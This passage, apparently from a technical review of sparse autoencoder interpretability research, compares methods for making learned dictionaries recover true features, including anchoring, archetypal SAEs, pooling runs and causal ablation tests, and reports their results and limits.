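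The regularised latents also seemed better for steering. The researchers added a latent's atom to the model's activations during text generation, and a language model judged whether the text had moved towards the latent's described concept. The success rate was 6.3% without the penalty and 13.0% with it, counting only latents with a valid description. All 300 latents sampled without the penalty had one, but only 185 of the 300 sampled with it did. Counting the other 115 as failures lowers the success rate with the penalty to 8.0%.

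### Anchors and archetypes

If the loss leaves several dictionaries equally good, we can use information from outside the loss to choose between them. Tang and colleagues' method, feature anchoring, adds a penalty that pulls some latents' encoder rows and decoder atoms towards directions already known to be meaningful.

They tested it on synthetic data with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, using SAEs with 16,000 latents, and scored only the features they had not anchored. They counted a feature as recovered if its similarity to some latent's encoder row was above 0.95.

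| SAE | Recovered without anchors | Recovered with anchors |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 84.9% | 87.6% |
| BatchTopK | 84.8% | 89.4% |
| Matryoshka | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| ReLU | 0% | 0% |

Anchoring some features helped the SAE find others, but the gains were small. For ReLU SAEs, the average best similarity rose from 0.205 to 0.246.

Anchoring some features doesn't always determine the rest. Suppose the true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and one latent is anchored to the first. Two spare latents both have the encoder row (0, 1/√2), and their atoms are (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2. On the input (0, 1), each has coefficient 1/√2, and together they reconstruct the input exactly. Neither is active on (1, 0). The loss is zero, but each spare atom is 45 degrees away from the second feature.

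The true features behind image embeddings from the vision model CLIP are unknown, so Tang and colleagues used the average embeddings of 30 ImageNet classes as anchors and also measured recovery against class averages. Anchoring raised the recovered share from 0% to 24%. This shows that the SAE learned directions close to class averages, but not that CLIP uses those directions as features. The averages of similar classes may also lie close together, so a latent anchored to one class could count as recovering another. The experiments measure recovery, not agreement between seeds, so they don't show how much anchoring would reduce seed dependence.

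In 2025, Thomas Fel and colleagues proposed archetypal SAEs, which use the data to constrain the dictionary. Each atom must be a weighted average of data points, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1, so it lies in the data's convex hull. Fel and colleagues found that this constraint made dictionaries more consistent on vision models, though shared starting weights may explain the improvement.

Restricting atoms to weighted averages of samples can exclude the true dictionary even when the data determine it. Suppose the true dictionary has three perpendicular atoms in three dimensions, and each sample combines two of them with coefficients between 1 and 2. The samples lie in three planes, and the lines where these planes intersect give the directions of the atoms. But in any weighted average of samples, each atom's coefficient is at most twice the sum of the other two, so every permitted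 atom is at least 19 degrees from every true one.

Gerasimov and colleagues tried archetypal SAEs on language-model activations but could not get competitive reconstruction.

### Reweighting the loss and pooling runs

Unstable features contribute little to reconstruction, so Gerasimov and colleagues tried giving more weight to the directions in which activations vary least. If r is the reconstruction error of one activation and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, they minimised

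rᵀ(Σ + λI)^(−α) r.

Setting α = 0 gives the ordinary squared error, and larger values of α give low-variance directions more weight. Increasing α could reduce the share of unstable features, but it made explained variance much lower.

They had more success combining runs. They collected the atoms of several SAEs and kept an atom only if its cosine similarity to every atom already kept was below 0.7. They estimated how often each remaining atom reappeared across the runs, then initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 atoms that reappeared most often and trained it on about 2 million more tokens.

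The new SAE had far fewer unstable features than an ordinary one, explained almost as much variance, and scored about as well on SAEBench. Its latents detected known concepts slightly better (0.673 against 0.656), but it scored lower at selectively disrupting one concept (0.090 against 0.107). An SAE built from the atoms that reappeared least often did worse than a randomly initialised one given the same short training. The main drawback of pooling is that researchers must first train several SAEs.

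Pooling can remove mistakes that vary between runs, such as an atom that one run missed because training got stuck, but not mistakes that every run makes. If each run merges two features that always appear together, the merged atom will reappear every time and be among the first selected. The pooled SAE's high reappearance rate is also weak evidence of success, because Gerasimov and colleagues selected its atoms for reappearing across runs. Comparing two pooled SAEs built from separate sets of runs would be more informative.

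### Evidence that would support recovery

Planted features give the most direct evidence, because we can compare the learned atoms with the true ones. But a method that succeeds on planted features may fail on a language model, as the five-step encoder did. The planted features in that test were about equally common and had no hierarchy. A more demanding test would include rare features, parent features that are active whenever their children are, and features that share a plane. We should also report similarity to the true features separately from similarity between runs, as Wang and colleagues did.

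Gerasimov and colleagues' control, a GPT-2 with random weights, would be useful for each of these methods. If a method's runs agree nearly as much on the random model as on the trained one, the agreement probably comes from the method's rule for choosing atoms rather than from anything the language model has learned.

Causal tests check what happens when we change a latent. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) reports such a test on a small network that represents 22 known features in eight dimensions. Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on it and counted a feature as recovered if some atom had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it. Bal then presented each feature alone, set the matched latent's coefficient to zero, and compared the change in that feature's output with the average change in the other features' outputs.

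| SAE | Features matched | Matched latent never active | Median ratio of target to other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 4 | 22 of 22 | 2 | 134 |
| k = 13 | 18 of 22 | 3 | 68 |

Most matches in the better SAE therefore had large and specific effects. The two exceptions had similarities above 0.999, yet the matched latent was never active when the feature was present. In both cases, the network had placed two features in opposite directions, and the SAE had learned one atom for the pair. Since the coefficients were nonnegative, the latent responded to only one of the two features. Both still counted as recovered because matches were scored by absolute cosine similarity.

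Two runs could make this mistake in the same way and agree perfectly. Comparing signed similarities would reveal the mistake. Signed coefficients would let one latent respond to both features.

Bal also tested a published SAE for GPT-2 on 83 hand-written concepts. Only seven concepts had a close enough match among the SAE's atoms, and one of the seven matching latents was never active when its concept was present. Seven matches are too few to estimate a failure rate. A handful of atoms were the closest match for dozens of unrelated concepts, so being the nearest atom to a concept is weak evidence that the atom represents it.

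Passing a causal test doesn't prove recovery either. In the small network, Bal could increase either feature of an opposite pair by pushing the same atom in one direction or the other, even though the SAE had no separate latent for each feature. Li's ablation test on image encoders compares the effects of matching latents from two seeds, so both latents could represent the same mixture of features and still pass.
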